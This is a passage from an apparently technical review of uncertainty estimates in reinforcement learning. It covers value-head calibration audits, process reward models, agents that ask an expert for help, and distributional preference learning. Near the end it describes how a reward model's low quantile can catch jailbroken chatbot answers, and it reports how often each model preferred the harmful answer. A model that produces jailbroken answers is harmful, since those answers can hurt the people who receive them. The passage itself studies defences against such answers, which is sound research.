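Prasad also recalibrated the heads by fitting a rule that rescales the predicted gaps without changing their order. On RiskyGrid, the rescaled head had no refuted predictions and kept 98% to 99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, the rule shrank the largest gaps to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the head no longer predicted any real trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the MinAtar heads contained no usable information about risk. The result may show less than that, because a correct head should predict almost no trade-offs in a game that has almost none.

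Prasad audited a pretrained QR-DQN on full Atari Breakout and refuted all 14 top predictions. The predicted gaps averaged 0.184, while the simulated gaps averaged 0.000. In Seaquest the predicted gaps were small, and Prasad could refute only 2 of 14. These agents had trained without random action repeats, so the predicted spread could not have come from randomness in the game.

### Two mistakes that ruin an audit

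Prasad's first two audits gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the state of a game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. The returns appeared to have no spread, which made every predicted risk look false. Prasad noticed the error only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

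The second mistake was to ignore sampling noise. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the measured gap is positive even when the true gap is zero. With 200 simulated games per action in one highly variable Breakout state, noise alone produced an average gap of 0.07 and a gap above 0.22 one time in twenty. Prasad had used a fixed threshold of 0.05 and counted two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs as confirmed, but all of these were noise. The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 2,000 games instead of 200 reduces it by a factor of about 3.2. The final audit also compared each state's gap with that state's own noise level.

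The audit compares pairs of actions, which limits what it can show about deferral. If a head wrongly predicts a wide range of returns for both actions, the errors cancel and the audit does not detect them. The audit also does not measure whether a head correctly predicts that things could go badly whatever the agent does. An overseer deciding whether to step in needs to know whether wide predicted ranges precede failures, which Prasad did not test.

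### Language-model critics

*Start Classifying* tested the mean of a categorical head's distribution, which is easier to get right than the distribution's shape. The test used 7,680 partial solutions, four from each attempt at a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. The model finished each partial solution 256 times, and the share of correct answers estimates the true chance of success with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points.

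The gains of nearly a fifth in Brier score and ECE reported earlier come from this comparison. The worst calibration error in any confidence group also fell by 27.9%, from 0.42 to 0.30, which still left the categorical critic 30 percentage points off in that group. The largest improvement was on partial solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed. The scalar critic was too optimistic about these and had a Brier score of 0.296, against 0.121 for the categorical critic. An overseer looking for failing attempts would care most about these cases.

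The paper also reports more balanced training signals with the categorical critic. Late in training, the average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and +0.23 for right answers with the scalar critic, compared with −0.47 and +0.46 with the categorical critic. If a critic's average estimate is correct and a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the ratio of the wrong-answer size to the right-answer size should be $p/(1-p)$. This equals 1 only when half of the attempts succeed, so equal sizes alone are not a sign of calibration. The comparison with 256 continuations is better evidence of calibration.

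Several controls tested where the gain in problem-solving came from. The table gives the average score on the five competition benchmarks.

| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| One-hot (all the weight on one bin) | 14.86 |
| Two bins, success and failure | 15.50 |
| Scalar | 15.88 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma$ = 2 bin widths | 16.48 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma$ = 0.75 bin widths | 18.74 |

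The one-hot critic did worse than the scalar one, so having many outputs is not enough. Spreading the target over neighbouring bins helped, but spreading it too widely lost most of the gain. The direct calibration test compared only the scalar and HL-Gauss critics, so it does not show which part of HL-Gauss improved calibration.

These calibration figures concern only the mean. The researchers did not compare the head's variance or intervals with outcomes. When returns are 0 or 1, a correct variance would add no information to a calibrated mean.

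The paper gives one example of how the mean might serve as a warning. Two attempts at the same problem began sensibly, but one left out a valid case and reached 49 instead of 70. The critic's estimate stayed high throughout the correct attempt but fell sharply after the omission in the other. One example is not enough to establish how often the estimate falls after such errors.

Other language-model critics use the whole distribution in training. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains three quantile heads with a loss that narrows the lower tail, to limit the influence of noisy rewards, and widens the upper tail, to encourage exploration. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tail shaping but replaces the quantile heads with a model that gradually transforms random noise into a distribution of returns. After training on science questions with noisy labels, average accuracy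 on science and mathematics was 37.3% with a standard critic, 39.6% with DVPO and 40.3% with DFPO.

These methods improve accuracy but make the spread harder to interpret. If designers deliberately narrow the lower tail, it no longer estimates how bad the outcome could be. DVPO also penalises disagreement among its three heads, which removes much of the information an ensemble would provide. *DisPPO*, which has a quantile critic, and *Beyond Scalar Critics*, which combines bins with quantiles, also use distributions to improve training.

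### Process reward models

A process reward model scores partial solutions, and developers often read its score as the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested that reading on MATH-500, which has moderately difficult problems, and on the much harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Six language models wrote the solutions, and the researchers estimated the true chance of success by having the model that wrote each partial solution finish it several times.

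The reward model's scores were too high, especially on hard problems. R1-Qwen-7B solved only about 14% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, and the calibration error on its solutions was 0.51. One cause is that the reward model has no information about which model will finish a partial solution, so it gives the same score whether that model is weak or strong.

Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate, and trained it on 500 questions from the MATH training set. For the 10th percentile, an overestimate adds nine times as much loss as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is a value that the success rate exceeds 90% of the time. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) of the original score and of the new median.

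| Model writing the solutions | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

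Standard recalibration methods, which apply one correction curve to all scores, did less well on AIME than the new layer, which can use the content of the question and the position of the step. But when ECE was computed with all confidence groups weighted equally, the layer slightly increased the error on MATH-500 for two of the six models, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The AIME improvements also call for caution, because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems on a single attempt. A predictor that always gave a success probability near zero would be very well calibrated there without distinguishing one problem from another. Park and colleagues note that ECE can give good scores to predictions that collapse in this way.

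### What the predicted percentiles mean

This layer predicts a success rate, whereas a critic predicts whether one attempt will succeed, so the width of these percentiles differs in meaning from the spread of a critic's return distribution. The percentiles will be far apart if the layer cannot distinguish partial solutions with a 20% chance of success from others with an 80% chance. This is the kind of epistemic uncertainty that pair prediction measures, and the layer can learn it because the training data contain several outcomes for each case.

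Sampling noise widens the predicted distribution. With only eight continuations per partial solution, if the true success rate is exactly 50%, the observed rates have 10th and 90th percentiles of 25% and 75%. A layer that fitted these data perfectly would output that range even if the true rate were always 50%. More continuations would reduce the noise.

Park and colleagues used the 10th percentile to decide how many solutions to generate for each question. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer is

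$$n = \frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up, which is 7 attempts for $p$ = 0.5 and 44 for $p$ = 0.1. With the original, overconfident scores, the rule requested about one attempt per question out of a maximum of 64. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, this gave an accuracy of 22.8%, compared with 47.6% when every question got all 64 attempts. With the corrected scores the rule used 64% of the attempts and reached 46.2%.

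On AIME, the corrected rule used 91% to 100% of the attempts, so it treated most problems as hard. Accuracy fell for some models (from 26.7% to 18.0% for R1-Qwen-7B) and rose for others (from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B). Each problem accounts for about 1.7 percentage points, so a few problems could explain these differences.

More attempts help little when success is very unlikely. At a 0.1% chance per attempt, 64 attempts give only a 6% chance of at least one correct answer. Park and colleagues suggest the system could instead abstain on such questions or pass them to a stronger model, but they did not test this.

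### When recalibration makes things worse

Separately trained quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 90th percentile falls below the 80th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with conditional optimal transport. For a single number, the optimal map from one distribution to another matches their values in order, from lowest to highest, so the percentiles cannot cross. The network learns a separate map for each case from the reward model's internal representation, and it can predict any percentile without retraining.

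Ma and colleagues tested the method on three process reward models, each with the same six language models. The table shows how much the correction lowered the Brier score on average, compared with the original scores, so a negative number means the correction made predictions worse.

| Reward model | MATH-500, transport | MATH-500, quantiles | AIME, transport | AIME, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
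| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 44% | 25% | 66% | 47% |
| ReasonEval | 18% | 21% | 44% | 36% |
| Math-Shepherd | 6% | −16% | −52% | −62% |

The MATH-500 figures include problems from the training set, so the AIME figures are the fairer test. Large errors remained even in the best row. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, transport reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen's reward model from 0.77 to 0.42.

The comparison also does not show that transport beats Park and colleagues' method. Ma and colleagues used an adapted version of that method as their quantile baseline, and it had a Brier score of 0.30 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Park and colleagues reported 0.07 for the same pair of models. The uncorrected scores also differed, at 0.72 and 0.41, so the two set-ups are not comparable.

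The transport correction failed worst with Math-Shepherd, raising its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.47 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. Ma and colleagues explain that their method depends on the quality of the reward model's ranking and is sensitive to distribution shift. Their figures suggest, more specifically, that the correction moved scores in the wrong direction on AIME. On MATH-500, most of Math-Shepherd's error for this model came from scores that were too low, so a correction learned there would raise them. On AIME the scores were already too high, and after the correction, overestimates made up nearly all of the error. A developer who checked the correction only on moderately difficult problems could miss this, and the resulting system would defer least often on the hard problems where help is most useful.

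### Why did the games and the mathematics differ?

Much of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Prasad compared the shapes of two distributions at the states where the predicted difference was largest, which also selects the largest errors. *Start Classifying* measured the error of a mean, averaged over thousands of partial solutions. The same critic could do badly on Prasad's test and still do well on the one in *Start Classifying*.

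The tasks also differ. The mean of a binary return determines its whole distribution, whereas a MinAtar head must learn a full distribution of scores. The chance of solving a mathematics problem also varies widely from case to case, which gives the critic something to predict, while MinAtar had almost no real risk trade-offs. Both explanations are inferences from the experiments, and neither study tested them.

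Prasad suspects the training targets cause the errors, because C51, QR-DQN and IQN represent distributions differently but all learn from bootstrapped targets while the policy keeps changing. *Start Classifying* used final outcomes as targets instead. Prasad also found that the same architecture can fit the true distributions when it trains on them directly, which suggests the problem is the targets rather than the network. But the RiskyGrid agents also bootstrapped, and their predictions were accurate. Bootstrapping therefore can't be the whole cause, though it might reduce accuracy more in longer and more complicated games.

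The process reward models offer another hint that training targets affect accuracy. Math-Shepherd's developers labelled steps automatically by completing partial solutions and checking the final answers. The labels for Qwen's reward model combined several sources of judgement about each step. Before any correction, Math-Shepherd had the lower Brier score in all twelve combinations of language model and benchmark that Ma and colleagues tested. Labels based on final answers are closer to what the score is supposed to predict, which may explain the difference, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

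Changing only the targets would directly test whether bootstrapping matters. Researchers could retrain the critic from *Start Classifying* on bootstrapped targets and compare it with the same kind of continuations, or train a MinAtar agent's head on final returns and repeat Prasad's audit. Neither study did this, so the role of bootstrapping is plausible but unconfirmed.

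## Do agents do better when they ask for help on value uncertainty?

An agent that can ask a competent expert for help will usually outperform one that can't, no matter how it decides when to ask. An uncertainty score should therefore be compared with another rule for choosing when to ask, such as asking equally often at random. Scores based on value uncertainty have done well in small simulated tasks, though not every study made that comparison. In two studies of agents whose tasks changed after training, researchers tested signals other than value uncertainty and found random requests hard to beat.

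### Asking when returns vary

*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He et al., 2023) introduces HULA, a method in which an agent hands its next move to an expert whenever the variance of its return exceeds a threshold. The agent trains alone and can ask the expert for help only at deployment.

HULA does not need a distributional head. For each state and action, the agent learns the mean return $Q$ and the mean squared return $M$, and the variance is $M - Q^2$. The return now is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discounted return from the next step, and squaring that sum gives a recursion for $M$:

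$$M(s,a) = r^2 + 2\gamma r\,E[Q(s',a')] + \gamma^2 E[M(s',a')]$$

Take the earlier example in which state A leads to state B, where a coin toss pays 0 or 1. At B, $Q$ and $M$ are both 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. Suppose the step from A to B costs 0.1 and there is no discounting. At A, $Q$ is 0.4 and $M$ is 0.01 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.41, so the variance is 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25 again. HULA therefore gives a warning at A, where a categorical head with bootstrapped scalar targets has no spread. (The published formula leaves the $r$ out of the middle term, which would make the variance at A 1.35. The learned variances resemble simulated ones, so this is probably a misprint.)

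Singi and colleagues tested HULA in three grid worlds. In the trap world and the shortcut world, the agent knows where it is, but it moves in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Touching a trap ends the episode. In the third world, the agent sees only the 5 × 5 patch of cells around it, and patches in different places can look identical.

To check the variance estimates, the researchers simulated many episodes with the same policy and no expert. They then counted how many of the states HULA ranked highest for variance also ranked among the highest in the simulations.

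| World | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | 80% | 80% |
| Shortcut | 20% | 60% |
| Partial view | 80% | 70% |

An agent limited to five requests for help in the shortcut world would have made four of them outside the five most variable states. This may do little harm if many states there have similar variances.

The main baseline was an agent that trained with the expert available and was penalized for each call. Singi and colleagues varied this penalty and HULA's threshold to compare the two methods across different numbers of calls. The methods earned similar returns in the trap world. In the partial-view world, HULA did better with budgets of more than two and up to eight calls, and equally well with larger ones. HULA also needed no expert during training, while each penalty-trained agent in the slippery worlds called the expert about 70,000 times.

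The result was reversed in the shortcut world, where the penalty-trained agent learned to head for the dangerous shortcut because it could call the expert there. HULA had learned the value of each route for an agent acting alone, so it walked around the danger and missed the place where help would have gained the most. This problem applies to any value head trained without the helper. The head predicts what will happen if nobody steps in, which is useful for deciding whether to ask now but misleading for planning a route on which help will be available. However, no penalty setting produced a policy that finished the shortcut world with just two calls.

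### Noise that the expert can remove

In the slippery worlds, the moves of HULA's expert never slipped, an advantage few human helpers would have. The agent could already learn the best policy for those worlds by itself, so an expert whose moves also slipped would have had nothing to add. The agent would still have asked just as often, because the random slips would have kept the variance just as high.

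The partial-view world is a fairer test because the expert has more information there. It sees the whole map, while the agent may be unable to tell two corridors apart. High variance marks the places where that ambiguity matters.

Singi and colleagues built the noise and hidden state into these tasks, so the expert was likely to be able to help where variance was high. They also did not compare HULA with an agent that asks at random. The experiments show that an agent can learn to estimate the variance of its return and do better by using it to decide when to ask for help, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from the timing of the requests.

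*REALM* (2025) makes a similar assumption explicit for robots. It uses the entropy of the robot's action distribution to estimate how useful different kinds of human assistance would be. It assumes that variability in the robot's actions is generally meaningful and that the human can resolve the uncertainty almost optimally.

### Asking when value estimates disagree

Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used requests for another purpose, to speed up training. Their method, RCMP, gives one network five value heads, each of which learns from its own bootstrapped target. Where the heads disagree, the agent follows a teacher's advice. The score is the variance across heads, averaged over the available actions:

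$$\mu(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} \text{Var}_i\,[Q_i(s,a)]$$

The threshold in the first test task was a variance of 0.11. Five estimates spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.125, so the heads had to disagree widely before the agent asked for help.

In that task, an agent crosses a grid with holes, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling into a hole. An agent next to a hole falls in 25% of the time, whatever it does. Suppose it would otherwise reach the goal immediately. Its return is then 1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, so the variance is 0.75. An agent that asks for help when return variance is high would keep asking there forever, although no teacher can prevent the fall. Five well-trained heads would all predict a mean of 0.5, so an agent using RCMP would stop asking.

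Da Silva and colleagues compared RCMP with no advice, random advice, and "importance advising", in which the teacher gives advice when its value estimates for the best and worst actions are far apart. The agent could take up to 700 steps of advice from a teacher with the optimal policy. Over 200 repetitions, RCMP beat random advice and tied with importance advising while using less advice than either. Unlike RCMP, importance advising requires the teacher to have value estimates and watch every step.

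In the Atari game Pong, where the teacher was a trained agent that could win 21–0, RCMP beat all three baselines, again with less advice. This comparison used 20 repetitions, and the published bands around the learning curves are only 60% confidence intervals.

Some of RCMP's success might come from asking for advice early. The heads start from different random weights and converge during training, so their disagreement is highest at the beginning, when advice is probably most useful. Da Silva and colleagues did not test a simple rule that uses the whole advice budget at the start. In Pong, however, the random baseline also used up its advice quickly and still did worse, which suggests that it also mattered which states the agent asked about.

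The number of heads affects how steady the score is. With two heads, it spiked when the agent met new situations, while with 100 it declined smoothly. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir and Das (2022) add a model of the teacher so that the student can reuse past advice and ask only when both the student and the model are uncertain. They report that this may improve learning in several Atari games.

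In all these experiments, the benefit of asking for help was faster learning. A deployed agent that no longer learns gets only a better action at that moment, so the results don't carry over directly to oversight.

### Stopping at an intersection

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) tested both kinds of uncertainty in one driving task. A simulated 12-metre truck had to cross an intersection where obstacles hid some of the traffic. It earned 10 points for crossing and lost 10 for a collision or a near miss. The "helper" was a fixed rule that stopped the truck before the intersection if it could still brake in time, and otherwise left the decision to the agent.

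Hoel and colleagues tested a quantile-head agent that stopped when the standard deviation of its predicted return reached a threshold. They compared it with agents trained to maximise the average of their worst returns, which never hand over control. The table gives averages over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes of dense traffic.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
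| Quantile head, no stopping rule | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Stops at a standard deviation of 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s |
| Stops at 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| Stops at 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
| Trained on the worst 50% of returns | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Trained on the worst 10% of returns | 0.2% | 45.0 s |

The stopping rule cut collisions from 1.7% to 0.5% while adding less than two seconds to the crossing time. At a collision rate of 0.2%, crossings took about six seconds less with the stopping rule than with risk-averse training. The crossing times matter because a truck could avoid every collision by always stopping. Developers can also change the rule's threshold after training, while each level of risk aversion requires training a new agent.

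In one case the truck was waiting to cross, and an approaching car had slowed down behind another that was turning. The agent expected the car to turn too, so crossing at once had the highest mean return, but the predicted distribution included a small chance of a collision and had a variance of 12. Any variance threshold below 12 would have kept the truck at the line. The agent was unsure what another driver would do, which was a situation it had faced many times in training and one that waiting would resolve. Return spread works well in such cases, and the helper needs no special knowledge because stopping is nearly always safe.

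For unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues used a different agent, an ensemble of ten networks with the randomized priors described earlier. Cars in training drove at up to 15 metres per second, and the researchers gradually raised that limit to 25. Without a stopping rule, collisions increased sharply. When the truck stopped whenever the networks disagreed strongly, collisions fell almost to zero, but the truck ran out of time more often. The ensemble needed enough networks and the priors needed enough weight, or the networks agreed too closely for the rule to detect the unfamiliar speeds. Hoel and colleagues did not report whether the spread of a single quantile head would also have detected the fast cars.

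Their full method, an ensemble of quantile networks, can apply thresholds to both return spread and disagreement. With a threshold of 1.5 on the return standard deviation alone, 0.3% of episodes ended in a collision and crossing took 47.2 seconds. Adding a limit on disagreement eliminated the collisions and added 1.7 seconds to the crossing time. Tightening the return threshold to 1 also eliminated them, but crossing then took 71.1 seconds. The last few collisions apparently happened in situations that were rare in training, where disagreement was a more precise signal than spread.

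These agents faced real randomness that affected what they should do, as in Prasad's RiskyGrid. The results are weaker evidence about games like those in MinAtar, where Prasad could not confirm any real trade-offs.

### When the world changes after training

Faster cars are a mild change, because the truck's goal stays the same and the agent's inputs include the cars' speeds. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied a change that reveals when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. In testing the coin could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and kept running.

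The helper was a second agent trained on the changed levels. Trinh and colleagues tested five signals from the first agent's action distribution, including its entropy and the probability of the most likely action. They set thresholds from percentiles of each signal's values on the training levels, then compared success rates over 1,000 levels at equal rates of asking for help.

The agent did better with help than without it under all five signals, and no signal was clearly better than the others. But it mostly became uncertain and asked for help after it had missed the coin, when it reached the right-hand wall and found no coin. It rarely asked while passing the coin.

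The researchers next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data. It did better than the action-based signals when run on the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when run on the raw screen, perhaps because a coin occupies so few pixels. Neither version beat asking at random, which clearly beat the action-based signals. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps makes its first request after ten steps on average, so the expert can often steer it early in the level.

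Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible by training two request policies directly on the changed levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both far outperformed random requests. The policy given the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% against 13.4%) and relied instead on ledges, where coins often lay. They concluded that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all.

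They did not test a value head, but one that reads the same features would probably miss the coin too. Its predicted return would depend on progress to the right, and its spread could not reflect a coin that the features leave out. An ensemble of separately trained agents would help only if some of them had learned to seek the coin.

### A wider test of request signals

The same four researchers then built YRC-Bench (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*), which covers 19 tasks in mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation. The agent masters easier training tasks alone and has access to an expert only in the test tasks, which differ from the training ones. At every step of a test task, it can take control or hand control to the expert.

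The benchmark subtracts points for each step the expert controls. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, a penalty setting of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 points per step. At a setting of 1, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about nothing. Danesh and colleagues scored each method across the range of settings, so a method could not win by always asking for help.

They compared 23 methods. The signals were again either measures of the action distribution, such as entropy, or anomaly detection with Deep SVDD, applied to the screen, the internal features, the action probabilities or combinations of these. None used the spread of a value head. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 tasks, and asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several tasks. The action-based signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 tasks,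 so anomaly detection's advantage in CoinRun did not generalise.

The request rules were a bigger problem than poorly chosen thresholds. To set thresholds without access to the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues simulated the change to test conditions by training a weaker agent on fewer tasks and using the original agent as its expert. Using the real test conditions instead made little difference in most tasks, but replacing the request rule with one trained on the test tasks produced substantial gains in 10 of the 19. Among rules trained that way, those that used the raw observations did better in 15 tasks than those that used only the agent's internal state. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

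Detecting a change accurately may not improve what the agent does. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the body of a simulated walking robot three to five times heavier. A simple detector separated normal from changed conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Yet penalising risky plans did not improve control, and retraining the controller damaged its performance under normal conditions. Corrections trained for the particular change did help. The robot had no expert to call, and the detector might have been enough if it had. But such a detector would fire throughout the changed task, so it could not by itself identify the best moments to use a limited number of expert calls.

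### Robots that trigger an intervention

The trend of a value estimate can also trigger an intervention, without any measure of spread. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, used this approach on a real robot arm that learned five tasks, including inserting memory modules and folding towels. They rejected a threshold on the value itself, because a robot often passes through low-value states while making contact or adjusting its grip. Their score grows when the value $V$ stops rising:

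$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the expected gain per step, $\Delta V$ is the actual gain, and the discount $\gamma_r$ gives less weight to older steps. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 and the value stalls at 0.3 for five steps. Ignoring the discount, the score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The same stall at 0.9 gives 0.01, because the task is nearly complete.

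When the score is high, a learned recovery policy takes over and steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier episode. In the baseline, a human decided when to step in. UniIntervene reduced the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and its final success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for the baseline. With 100 test episodes per method, the difference in success could be due to chance, but human control fell in all five tasks. The experiment tested the trigger and the recovery policy together, so it does not show how good the trigger is on its own.

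A developer with records of failed attempts can also train a failure detector on them. *SAFE* (2025) labels each robot attempt as a success or a failure, trains a detector to score the likelihood of failure, and stops the robot or calls a human when the score passes a threshold. This score is closer than a variance to what the deferral rule requires.

Human help during training can change what a value head's spread measures. *GAINS* (2026) trains a quantile critic on robot tasks in which people step in late or inconsistently, and the critic models the resulting variation in returns. The method uses that distribution to explore cautiously, not to request help. If a developer used it to trigger requests for help, some of its spread would reflect the operators' timing rather than the difficulty of the task.

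### Matching the score to the task

Return spread helped when the agent had seen the uncertainty in training and the helper could reduce it by seeing more of the map, avoiding the slips, or waiting for a car to turn. Disagreement among value estimates helped when the agent lacked experience, such as early in training or with cars faster than any it had seen. An agent that may face both situations has good reason to use both scores, as Hoel and colleagues' combined rule did.

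If the agent's features leave out what has changed, as they seem to have done in CoinRun, neither score is likely to be enough. A separate monitor that processes the raw observations directly is more promising in that case. Asking for help at random is a simple fallback, and any proposed score should have to outperform it.

HULA and RCMP learned scalar value estimates, and Hoel and colleagues used quantiles, so none of the value scores in these experiments came from a categorical head. A C51 head could supply a return variance for the same stopping rule, but the spread added by its projection (a standard deviation of 0.88 in the earlier example) could account for most of a threshold of 1. A developer would need finer bins or a looser threshold, and should compare the resulting agent with one that asks for help at random at the same rate.

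## What does spread mean in a reward model trained on human preferences?

Suppose ten people rate two chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The first answer gets five 1s and five 5s, perhaps because it complies with a request that half the raters think the chatbot should refuse. The second gets ten 3s. Both average 3, so an ideal scalar reward model scores them the same. For the first answer, an ideal categorical head trained on the individual ratings puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5, which gives a variance of 4. For the second, it puts all its probability on 3, which gives a variance of 0.

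The model has predicted the ratings exactly, so the variance of 4 is aleatoric and more ratings would not reduce it. Another reviewer would give a 1 or a 5, depending on who the reviewer is. Someone has to decide what the chatbot should do when people disagree about such a request. *RewardUQ* (2026) deals with epistemic uncertainty instead, using upper and lower bounds on the reward that reflect the limited size of the training set.

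### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not among the model's inputs. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and momentary mistakes. In the paper's example, a college-advice chatbot learns from customers, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, and the few customers who need the grant lose a great deal.

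Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%, and leaving it out is worth 0. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores the mention at ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the omission. The score is negative despite the positive average because comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

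Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another response. They tested this on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its own number to every rater. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth twice its number to half the raters and nothing to the rest, so its average value is still its number. Option 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than option 0.5 but a lower Borda count (0.5 versus 0.6). The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count.

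### Learning a distribution from choices

Distributional preference learning (DPL) predicts a range of scores for each response, which is meant to cover the different hidden contexts. One version outputs a mean and a variance. The other is a categorical head with probabilities $p_i$ on evenly spaced values $u_i$. Both train on ordinary comparisons. The categorical version computes the chance that a random score for response $a$ beats a random score for response $b$:

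$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i(a)\,p_j(b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Training raises this probability for the choices that raters made.

Wins and losses can reveal spread when an answer is compared with several others. The contested answer, with five 1s and five 5s, wins half the time against the answer with ten 3s, just as it would against an identical answer. But it also wins half the time against an answer that everyone rates 4 or one that everyone rates 2, while the answer with ten 3s always loses to the 4 and always beats the 2. A response whose win rate hardly depends on its opponent is therefore probably contested.

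In the test with numbered options, DPL correctly predicted high variance above 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues then turned to HH-RLHF, where half the comparisons ask which answer is more helpful and half ask which is more harmless. A model trained on the combined data does not know which question the rater was answering. To measure the effect, they compared the variation between responses with the spread predicted for each one:

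$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means} + \text{average predicted variance}}$$

A lower $r^2$ indicates more hidden context. With the mean-variance head, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical head, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both heads gave their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, but a single value means little by itself, since 0.53 is the mean-variance head's result on the combined data and the categorical head's result on the harmlessness data alone. A developer who wants to audit a dataset this way needs a baseline from the same kind of head.

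Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A jailbroken answer is often both helpful and harmful, so a head trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons should give it a wide distribution that extends to low scores. They therefore scored answers by their 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the predicted distribution falls below. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts for which each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

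| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01 quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

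Using the low quantile instead of the mean more than halved the categorical head's failures without reducing helpfulness accuracy. But the head's mean had done worse than the scalar model, so it is fairer to compare the scalar model's 25.1% failure rate with the low quantile's 13.4%. The experiment scored existing pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot. It also didn't check whether people disagreed about the answers that got wide distributions.

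### What comparisons cannot determine

For the mean-variance version, the probability of a preference is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

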